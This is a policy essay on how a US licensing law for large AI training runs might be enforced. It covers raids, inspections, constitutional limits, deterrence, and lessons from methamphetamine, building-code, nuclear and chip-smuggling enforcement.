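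Many cases would not need a raid. If the project rented its chips, investigators could order the cloud provider to preserve its records while they sought a warrant. The provider could then copy the disks and suspend the account. This would also protect other customers. In June 2011, FBI agents investigating one client of a Virginia data center took racks of servers belonging to several customers, which knocked unrelated websites offline.

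Officers raiding a hidden site would worry most about what people inside could do in the first few minutes. Police must normally knock, announce themselves and wait briefly before forcing a door. In *United States v. Banks* (2003), the Supreme Court accepted a wait of 15 to 20 seconds because a suspect could flush cocaine down a toilet in that time. Judges can waive the knock if there is good reason to fear that someone will destroy evidence. But a developer can delete or copy a model from another city, so entering unannounced is of little use unless the officers also cut the site's network connection.

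A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Over an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits a second, someone could send it elsewhere in

(800 × 8) ÷ 10 = 640 seconds

or about 11 minutes. A data center's 100-gigabit connection would take about one minute, and the file also fits on a portable drive.

Officers would want to leave the machines on at first. Switching them off would erase the newest weights from the chips' memory and could lock the disks, because the encryption keys are often in memory too. When the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, in 2013, agents made sure to seize his laptop while it was open and logged in. At an AI site, specialists would have to isolate thousands of machines from the internet and copy the job records and the latest checkpoint before turning off the power.

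Removing the hardware would take much longer. A run of 10^25 operations in 90 days needs about 3,200 H100s, or 400 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, 52 tonnes in total. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time needs about 520 tonnes of servers. Police could seal the building and guard it while a court decided what to do with the equipment. To keep the chips permanently, the government would need a law allowing forfeiture, and a landlord or leasing company that knew nothing of the crime could ask for its property back.

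### Why weights are unlike drugs

Seizing a disk of model weights, unlike seizing heroin, may not reduce the supply, because other copies may exist. A raid still stops unfinished training and takes away the chips the group would need to train a successor. But if a dangerous model is already complete, one surviving copy is enough to run it.

Investigators would therefore have to trace the copies. Network records might show where a large file went, and hosting companies could use a fingerprint of the file to search for identical ones. But changing a single number in the file changes its fingerprint, so the search would find only copies that no one had tried to disguise.

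A ban on possession would let police pursue people who had copied a model without training it. Reason reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of its "precursor" traits. Banning possession makes sense for a stolen model that a court has declared illegal, but is much harder to justify for a model that thousands of people downloaded when it was lawful. Congress would need to give those people notice and time to delete it.

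The government would also have to decide whether to destroy the copies it seized. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But prosecutors may need the weights to prove what the model could do, and the defense is entitled to examine important evidence. Federal law keeps child abuse images in government or court custody and lets defense experts examine them there. A secure facility could similarly hold one copy of the weights until the appeals were over, though it would become a target for thieves.

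A public trial could also reveal how to build the model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how American courts might treat AI restrictions, notes that the government often avoids prosecuting leaks because a trial might disclose more secrets. Judges can approve summaries in place of classified documents, but a summary is a poor substitute if the defense disputes how experts measured a training run or tested a model.

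### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment applies to inspections, though less strictly than to criminal searches. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled for a San Francisco tenant who had refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. But the Court also held that an inspector can get a warrant without suspecting anyone of a violation, as long as reasonable standards, such as the building's age or the time since the last visit, justify the inspection. *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, extended the warrant requirement to the private areas of businesses.

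The warrant requirement has an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for others like it: a substantial government interest, a need for inspections without warrants, and a statute that limits when, where and what officials may search.

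AI regulators could probably meet the first condition easily, but the industry might not qualify as closely regulated. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated and noted that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation. A careful statute would therefore require inspectors to get an administrative warrant when a company refused entry, and would let judges issue warrants without telling the company first. Inspectors could then still arrive unannounced, which is necessary for random chip checks.

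Police may be tempted to use inspections as criminal searches because the standard is lower. *Burger* allows inspectors to pass on evidence of crimes they come across. But in cases about burned buildings, the Court has required an ordinary criminal warrant once the main purpose of a search is to gather evidence of a crime. An AI inspector who came to check serial numbers and found signs of a secret run would be wise to stop, secure the machines and call the FBI.

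### Free speech and code

Developers could also argue that writing and training a model is speech. They would cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and needed a government license to publish it. A federal district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 an appeals court panel agreed, but limited its ruling to source code, which people can read, as opposed to object code, which is written for machines. As Mark and Scher stress, the case is not binding precedent, and other courts have since given code less protection the more its importance lies in what it does.

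They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which even specialists cannot read. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers even though its foundations and fire exits are purely functional. Cities can require a building permit even though parts of the design are expressive. By the same reasoning, requiring a permit to run a program on 30,000 chips should be easier to defend than banning publication of the program.

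A rule that requires approval before publication is a *prior restraint*, which courts view with suspicion. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept licensing for model releases as an administrative restraint if it has enough procedural safeguards. The usual test comes from the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and requires a quick decision and prompt court review. The open-ended pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would be vulnerable under that test because for months or years a developer would have no official to apply to.

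Restrictions on publishing research face a stricter test, under which the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case six months later after similar information appeared elsewhere. The government would usually have a much weaker case against a paper on a more efficient way to train models, since the paper's dangers would depend on what other people did with it.

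### Vague terms and delegated crimes

A criminal law must make clear what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision about crimes that involve "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because judges had to guess how much risk was enough. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, which is open to the same objection. But the Act lists six such characteristics, and a court could save the provision by limiting it to those six.

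Some items on the list are also vague. According to Reason, one is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Lawyers could argue about whether the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly". The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If that is right, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already use, and the sponsors would have trouble arguing for a narrower reading.

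A compute threshold avoids most of this, but only if officials keep it up to date, and each update would change what counts as a crime. Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a criminal law if it gives the agency a principle to follow. In *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, because Congress had required a finding of imminent danger to public safety and listed factors to consider. The new department's power to redefine "advanced" AI would be easier to defend in court if the statute similarly listed what the department must consider, such as test results and gains in training efficiency.

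An existing agency would have more trouble creating such a power itself. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that licensing needs new legislation. They see slow rulemaking as the largest legal obstacle to licensing, because the technology may change before the ordinary process is finished.

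### Whether a ban on superintelligence comes too late

A ban defined by its outcome risks being enforced too late. If police had to wait until a superintelligent system existed before raiding the building that housed it, the system might be able to defeat them. Ganglani argues more mildly that a definition that is too broad outlaws ordinary research, while one that is too narrow "catches nothing until it is too late".

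Attempt charges solve part of the problem. A person can be guilty of attempting to build a bomb without producing one that works, and a company's announcement that it was building superintelligence would be evidence of intent. But a more cautious company could say it was building a better programming assistant and did not know the result would surpass humans. That might be true, because developers cannot reliably predict what a training run will produce. Recklessness would be easier to prove than intent, but a jury would still have to decide how likely superintelligence was and whether the developer knew of the risk.

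The argument therefore succeeds against a bare ban on superintelligence but is much weaker against the whole bill. The pause applies to any run of 10^25 operations or more, whatever it produces, and the precursor rules apply to abilities that come before superintelligence. Nuclear law similarly bans unauthorized bombs but relies on licenses for reactors and nuclear material to stop people long before they have a bomb. The ban on superintelligence can justify severe penalties, but police would mostly enforce the rules on compute and permits.

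These earlier triggers also cover more harmless projects. Casar is now considering a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. A ban on that activity could apply before a dangerous model existed. Reason points out that the term appears only once in the current bill, without a definition. Engineers use AI for everything from finding bugs to designing experiments, so a workable offense would have to specify how much of the research a person must still direct.

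### Civil liberties and judicial review

Even a lawful raid can ruin an innocent business, since a startup that loses its servers for six months may go bankrupt before anyone brings charges. Screening methods for finding hidden sites would flag many more innocent sites than illegal ones. An administration could also misuse its powers to investigate companies that had criticized it. Researchers might avoid legitimate work near the threshold if a reckless mistake could send them to prison.

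The standard safeguard is a judge's approval, but judges often review warrants quickly. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley studied more than 33,000 warrant applications in Utah. Judges eventually approved 98 percent of them, and the median review took three minutes. The approval rate could be high partly because police rarely submit weak applications. Still, three minutes is not long enough to check a claim that a building's power use indicates a run of 10^25 operations.

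An AI statute could require an independent technical expert to review the affidavit whenever the case for a raid relied mainly on power, heat or satellite data. It could also require investigators to try less drastic steps first, such as a records request or an inspection under an administrative warrant, unless they showed that these would give the suspect time to destroy or move the model. Emergency shutdown orders could expire within days unless a judge renewed them.

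Federal rules allow people who have been searched to file a motion for the return of their property, and defendants can challenge a warrant if the affidavit contained deliberate or reckless falsehoods. An owner who is never charged usually gets no compensation for lost business. Congress could create a fund for such owners, which would cost little compared with the chips involved and give agencies a reason to check their evidence before a raid. These safeguards would not help a company whose weights leaked in government custody, so the statute would also need security standards for the officials who seized them.

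## What similar enforcement has achieved

No country has yet enforced a law against training AI without a license, so evidence on how well such a law might work has to come from other fields. Four have useful records: illegal drugs, construction, nuclear weapons, and the AI chips that the United States tries to keep out of China.

### Shutting down two drug suppliers

In mid-1995 the DEA closed two companies that may have supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine in the United States. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked what happened next, mainly in California, using data on drug purchases by law enforcement, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests of people under arrest. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half and treatment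 admissions by 35 percent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent.

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months. Felony methamphetamine arrests had fallen by half, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

The study compares the periods before and after a single event, so something else may have contributed, though few other explanations would fit such a sudden change. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) ranks the shutdown among the largest and most abrupt cuts in drug supply in any developed country in 40 years, and warns that its effects may be a poor guide to those of ordinary enforcement.

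The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. Replacing TSMC or one of the three memory makers would take years, so a cut in chip supply could last much longer than the methamphetamine shortage. But a drug laboratory uses up its ingredients with every batch, while a chip works for years, so the cut would not stop anyone who already had enough chips. A group without enough chips could wait for training methods to improve. If they became six times as efficient each year, a run that needed 10^26 operations would need only about 7 × 10^24 after 18 months, and a fifteenth as many chips.

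### Limits on cold medicine

Methamphetamine producers had adapted to each of three earlier laws by switching to sources of ingredients that were still unregulated, according to Dobkin and colleagues. A 1988 law regulated bulk powders of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the drug's main ingredients, but not tablets. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets. A 1996 law restricted large sales of other products containing the ingredients but exempted blister packs.

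Buyers in China have also obtained AI chips without breaking American export rules. Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 to comply with those rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department began requiring a license for it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

By 2004 many American drug laboratories were extracting pseudoephedrine from ordinary cold medicine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then limited customers nationwide to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month, and required them to show identification and sign a logbook.

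At first these rules seemed to work. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, counts more than 24,000 "lab incidents" in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007. These include dump sites and abandoned equipment as well as working laboratories. By 2010 the number was back above 15,000. Producers had learned to make small batches in a two-liter plastic bottle, which took less pseudoephedrine. They had also begun "smurfing", or recruiting groups of people who each bought the legal maximum at several stores. Some states linked the stores' logbooks electronically to block anyone who exceeded the limit, but this did not reduce the number of laboratories because each buyer could stay below the limit.

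An AI project could likewise avoid a reporting rule by splitting its chip orders among front companies. If sellers had to report orders of 1,000 chips or more, 33 front companies could each order 999 H100s and together have enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A reporting rule would therefore need the same ownership checks as a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers.

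Dobkin and colleagues separated the effect of the state laws from other changes in the drug market by comparing trends in states that had just restricted cold medicine with trends in the same months in states that had not. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent, but domestic production by only about 25 percent, because the effect was largest on small laboratories. The price of methamphetamine, adjusted for purity, did not rise. Positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals did not change significantly, which suggests that users got methamphetamine elsewhere.

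Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for the medicine. GAO found that this appeared to reduce the number of laboratories. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker also found that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on prices and concluded that drug use probably would not change much.

### The move to Mexico

Much of the replacement supply came from Mexico. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, large producers there switched to a method based on a different chemical, phenyl-2-propanone. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* reports that this method accounted for most of the methamphetamine available in the United States by 2010.

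American police now find very few methamphetamine laboratories. The DEA counted 60 in 2023, down from 23,700 in 2004. The DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) attributes part of the decline to industrial production in Mexico, whose quantity and quality American producers could not match. The decline alone therefore does not show that the 2005 law succeeded. Samples the DEA tested in 2023 averaged 94.9 percent purity, according to the Office of National Drug Control Policy's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas 2023 Efforts to Stop Methamphetamine Trafficking*. That year 36,251 Americans died of overdoses involving psychostimulants, mostly methamphetamine, although about two thirds of these deaths also involved fentanyl or another synthetic opioid.

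Closing American methamphetamine laboratories still did some good, because they catch fire and contaminate homes. GAO counts more than 21,000 children affected by them between 2002 and 2011. An AI regulator would gain less from driving unlicensed training abroad, since most of the danger comes from the finished model, which its owner can send anywhere over the internet.

The number of raids is also a poor measure of success. Among the laboratories police seized from 2008 to 2011 with a recorded capacity, more than 87 percent could make less than two ounces at a time. Meanwhile, Mexican organizations supplied about 80 percent of the market. An AI agency that counted raids could likewise appear successful if it closed many small sites but missed the one with most of the chips.

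Recent evidence on fentanyl is more encouraging. The DEA reports that the drug's purity fell throughout 2024 and that many Mexican producers were having trouble getting key ingredients. Some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling them because China was tightening its own controls. Others have begun to advertise substitute chemicals that the rules arguably do not cover. Ingredient controls can work across borders, but they need frequent updates and the supplying country's help.

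### Turkey's building amnesties

Unlike drug producers, who hide from the police, many Turkish builders broke the law openly. In 2018 Turkey's environment ministry estimated that more than half of the country's buildings, almost 13 million, violated building rules, according to a BBC report published after the 2023 earthquakes.

Also in 2018, the government offered an amnesty that let owners register illegal buildings by paying a fee. The law made owners responsible for earthquake safety and did not require an engineer to check it. Turkey had passed similar amnesties since the 1960s, so anyone building without a permit had good reason to expect another.

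On February 6, 2023, two large earthquakes hit southern Turkey and northern Syria, killing more than 53,000 people in Turkey. An official of the Turkish chamber of city planners told the BBC that up to 75,000 buildings in the affected area had received amnesties. We can't infer from this how many deaths the amnesties caused, because some of those buildings survived and some legal ones fell. The ground also shook harder in some places than the code required buildings to withstand. Within three weeks, prosecutors were investigating more than 600 people over collapsed buildings, and courts had jailed 184 of them to await trial.

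Private firms had inspected many of the newer buildings. Until 2019, builders could in practice choose the firm that inspected their work, the same conflict of interest that made pollution audits unreliable in Gujarat. The government then began to assign inspectors by computer, but most of the buildings in the earthquake zone were already standing by then.

Chile enforces a strict building code and makes the first seller of a building liable for structural defects for ten years. When an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck in 2010, about 525 people died, many of them in the tsunami that followed. The earthquake released about 500 times as much energy as the magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti that year. Haiti had no national building code, and estimates of its death toll range from under 100,000 to more than 300,000. Stricter enforcement helps explain the difference, but Chile is also much richer,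 and the Haitian earthquake was shallow and close to the capital.

*Public Sector Corruption and Major Earthquakes* (Escaleras, Anbarci and Register, 2007) examined 344 earthquakes between 1975 and 2003 and found that more people died in countries with more corrupt governments, even after adjusting for the earthquake's strength, its distance from population centers and the country's wealth. Corruption is only a rough stand-in for weak building enforcement, but the link is plausible because a bribe can buy a permit or a favorable inspection.

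The evidence on property is more direct. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) compared homes that faced the same wildfires. It found that a California home built in 2008 or later, under stricter fire codes, was about 40 percent less likely to burn down than one built in 1990.

Turkey's experience is a reason not to set the compute threshold for AI so low that many people will ignore it. No government will demolish 13 million buildings, so an amnesty becomes the easiest option. If an AI regulator lowered its threshold to 10^24 operations by 2029, it might find hundreds of businesses and universities training models without permits, and politicians might prefer to excuse them. Exceptions would be easier to refuse if only a few dozen companies reached the threshold. Congress would also have to decide what to do about models trained before the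 law took effect. Letting developers register those models for a fee without testing them would repeat Turkey's mistake.

### Iraq's hidden nuclear program

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research center, where they counted the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found it all present. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons program, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that routine inspections did not cover.

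One of its methods for enriching uranium used calutrons, which are machines with huge electromagnets. The United States had relied on calutrons in the 1940s and later abandoned them as inefficient. Foreign governments were watching mainly for purchases of more modern equipment, such as centrifuges. If regulators watched only the newest AI chips, an AI project could similarly use older chips or gaming cards, though it would need many more of them.

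Intelligence agencies also missed most of the program. When the Gulf War bombing began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Inspectors later found more than 20.

Inspectors found Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program because Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the United Nations Security Council demanded access to any site. Intelligence agencies and a defector told the inspectors where to look. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutrons away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September, another team found bomb design documents. Inspectors also learned of a crash plan, begun in August 1990, to take highly enriched uranium from the declared reactor fuel and make a single weapon before anyone noticed.

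In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider powers in countries that accept it. Those countries must report more of their activities, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for uranium and plutonium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. In 2004, while preparing its first report under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier.

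Inspectors with wide powers can also clear a country that is wrongly suspected. Nuclear inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported by March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States relied on its own intelligence and invaded anyway, and its search teams later confirmed the inspectors' finding.

But detection does not guarantee enforcement. In 1992 IAEA samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea refused, and it later built nuclear weapons.

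An AI regulator that visited only declared data centers could miss undeclared ones, as the IAEA missed undeclared nuclear sites in Iraq before 1991. It also couldn't rely on an equivalent of testing for uranium dust, one of the agency's best tools. The dust can remain in a building for years, but a training run leaves no similar trace once its operators have wiped the disks and removed the chips. A national regulator would, however, have the advantage of legal authority. Iraq opened its sites only after a military defeat, but an American judge can authorize a search within hours.

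### Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips

Export controls on AI chips are the closest existing test of how enforcement might work for AI, because they target the same hardware and involve some of the same agencies. The largest criminal case so far became public on March 19, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

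Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers containing restricted Nvidia chips as if for its own use. Brokers then allegedly sent most of the servers to China. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023 and involved about $2.5 billion of equipment. According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifically states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025.

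The defendants also allegedly set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Surveillance footage reportedly shows Sun and another person using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, which they put on the dummies (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). If so, they found a way around inspections that rely on serial numbers. An inspector could detect the dummies by switching the servers on and requesting a signed reply from each chip, as in a location check.

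The FBI investigated the case with BIS, the export-control agency. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public. Prosecutors say the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many servers. Inspectors could have discovered this much earlier by visiting its data centers and checking whether the servers worked.

Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Constantin reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) that Liaw denies the charges. Patel writes that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors did not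 charge Super Micro, which began an internal investigation and has received two subpoenas from securities regulators, according to Fortune (2026).

The $300 million case from October is at an earlier stage. The U.S. Department of Justice identifies the defendant as Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. He faces three counts. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipping the servers through other countries, and an FBI official said he had sold them to the Chinese government. No court has yet ruled on those allegations.

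### How many chips get through

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI tried to estimate the rest in two ways. It expressed the results in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

Epoch AI based its first estimate on indictments and press reports, which allege that smugglers diverted about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Its second estimate multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by their estimated sales, and gave a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing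 power in China and 3 percent of the world's.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. For the same set of allegations, a detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent.

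Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for almost nine tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. The gap is suspicious but does not prove that the missing chips went to China.

Trade records provide some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and said that its findings almost certainly understated the total.

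By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggling grew from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the increase came from faster chips, since the number of chips smuggled rose only from 169,000 to 280,000. Tighter export rules in 2025 also gave Chinese buyers more reason to use smugglers.

Enforcement has imposed some costs on buyers of smuggled chips. Smuggled servers may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, but smuggling has grown despite the markup. A licensing law might do better within the United States, because police could arrest buyers as well as sellers. American investigators get little help in China, because reselling smuggled chips is legal there. But customs officers could not stop a domestic sale, because it crosses no border.

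### How the four fields compare

| | Methamphetamine | Buildings | Nuclear weapons | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the target | From a plastic bottle to an industrial laboratory | Large and visible | Usually industrial plants | From one server to a large data center |
| Suppliers | Few makers of pseudoephedrine, more of other ingredients | Many builders and material sellers | Governments and a few specialized firms | One main chip fabricator, three memory makers, many resellers |
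| Substitutes | Other recipes and imports | Cheaper, weaker construction | Other ways to make bomb material | Rented chips abroad, older or Chinese chips, better training methods |
| Harm from one failure | Usually local | Up to hundreds of deaths in one collapse | Potentially hundreds of thousands of deaths | Small for one server, potentially very large for a dangerous model |

At a threshold of 10^26 operations, an illegal training site would be closer in size to a uranium enrichment plant than to a methamphetamine laboratory. This favors enforcement, although Iraq hid several large plants. At a much lower threshold, the record of drug enforcement suggests that authorities would close many small sites without reducing the total much.

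The strongest argument for controlling AI hardware is that few companies make the chips. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are used to make methamphetamine, also require large industrial plants, and The Oregonian reported in 2004 that nine factories made most of the world's supply. Controlling those factories became much less useful once methamphetamine producers had a recipe that needed neither ingredient. AI developers so far have no comparable replacement for advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. More efficient training methods may be a greater threat to the controls than substitute chips.

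How effective enforcement must be depends on how much harm one failure can do. Stopping half of a drug shipment can be worthwhile because the other half supplies fewer users. Export controls meant to slow a rival country can also partly succeed. Preventing even one dangerous model is much harder. The 32,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days are about 5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power. If police had stopped 95 percent of that smuggling, the rest would still have been enough for one such run. In practice, many buyers would hold those chips, and a group that gathered them in one place would create a 45-megawatt site, which is much easier to find than the individual shipments.

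## Developers, groups and states that would evade the rules

A licensing law would have to deal with very different evaders, such as a company that skips a safety test to save a month or a government that wants a military advantage. A rule that constrains one may have no effect on another.

### From careless companies to governments

A licensed company that cuts corners to reach the market sooner or spend less on testing is the easiest evader to control. It plans to stay in business, and inspectors can visit its data centers, employees can report it, and the regulator can suspend its license or refer its managers for prosecution. These powers work less well against a company that obeys its permit but tests its model halfheartedly, because an inspector can count computing operations much more easily than judge whether a tester tried to find problems.

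A company might instead move to a country with no licensing law. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the Department of Energy, thinks a laboratory could do this if it found supervision intolerable (Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*). He contrasts AI laboratories with banks, which supervisors can control because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. American inspectors and police would have no authority at the new site. But the company would still need chips, which the United States can refuse to export, and a release license if it wanted American customers. Congress could also apply the law to American citizens who work abroad.

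American law can reach even a company that claims to have no headquarters, as the cryptocurrency exchange Binance did. In 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to charges that included running an unlicensed money-transmitting business for American customers, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison, though President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Prosecutors would have much less leverage over an AI company that wanted no American customers, investors or staff.

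A hidden group inside the United States might want a powerful model for crime, profit or an ideological cause. The threat of losing a license would not deter it, because it has none, and a ban on unapproved releases would matter little if it plans to keep the model secret. It would still need chips, electricity and helpers it can trust, and if investigators found it, police could search the site and make arrests. These constraints are tight for a training run of 10^26 operations, which needs tens of megawatts, but much looser for a run a hundredth of that size. A project below the compute threshold would be legal.

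Thieves who copy a licensed model's weights don't need to train the model, so most controls on chips and electricity do not affect them. They can run a model with 400 billion parameters on one or two servers, each of which has eight H100s and draws about 11 kilowatts. The law therefore has to protect the weights mainly before they are stolen, through the security conditions in the developer's license. After a theft, police can charge the thieves and cloud providers can refuse to host the model, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

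A foreign government has its own police, courts and power stations, so American warrants and prison terms barely affect it. Export controls and sanctions can still slow its AI development, and spies can watch it. The American government could escape the rules too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license the Navy's reactors, and an AI statute could exempt military projects in the same way.

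### When the threat of punishment works

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a person who weighs only gains and losses will obey the law if

p × S > G

where p is the probability of punishment, S is the severity of the punishment, and G is the expected gain from the offense.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion could earn an extra $1 billion by launching a model without the required approval, and has a 30 percent chance of being punished. If the punishment were a year of the minimum fine in Senator Hawley's bill, or $365 million, the expected cost would be about $110 million, and the company would still expect to profit from breaking the law. The fine would have to exceed $3.3 billion to change that. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders and Casar bill would cost the owners all $50 billion, so it would outweigh the gain if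 the chance of punishment were just above 2 percent.

Criminal penalties are well suited to deterring executives, who have money, reputations and freedom to lose, run companies that are easy to find, and have lawyers to tell them what the penalties are. A prison term also punishes the executive personally, whereas shareholders pay for a fine on the company. But Congress could not make up for weak detection simply by lengthening sentences. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that people respond to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence.

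The formula also shows who will not be deterred. A small company with $15 million cannot pay more than that, whatever the fine. People who believe their AI will cure all disease, or save the world from a rival's worse one, may value G so highly that no sentence outweighs it. They may also have little reason to worry about a trial if they expect superintelligence to arrive first. In the Super Micro smuggling case, the co-founder's trial is set for almost three and a half years after the alleged scheme began.

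Governments are even harder to threaten with criminal law, because their officials are following orders in their own country. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and it has never brought any of them to trial. Sanctions or the threat of retaliation can deter a state, but a state that evades the rules may gain a lasting military advantage. Against governments and true believers, a licensing system therefore has to rely mainly on denying them what they need, for example by keeping them from getting chips or stealing model weights.

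### The case that licensing cannot be enforced

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) made an early and influential case against licensing. It argues that malicious developers will not apply for a license, so the government would have to find them, for example by making data centers report customers who use a lot of computing power. As training gets cheaper, the government would have to watch smaller and smaller customers. Unless every capable developer complied voluntarily, enforcement would require "extraordinary powers". Even those would work for "a few years" at most, because eventually too many people could afford to train an advanced model for anyone to police them.

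Their evidence was that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They also cited Falcon, then one of the best open language models, which took 60 days to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold annual fall for recent frontier models, so this part of the argument looks stronger now than it did in 2023.

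Falcon is a weaker example because nobody would have needed a permit for it. It had 40 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about a fortieth of the lowest threshold in the current American bills. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a rule for only the most powerful models might be more feasible.

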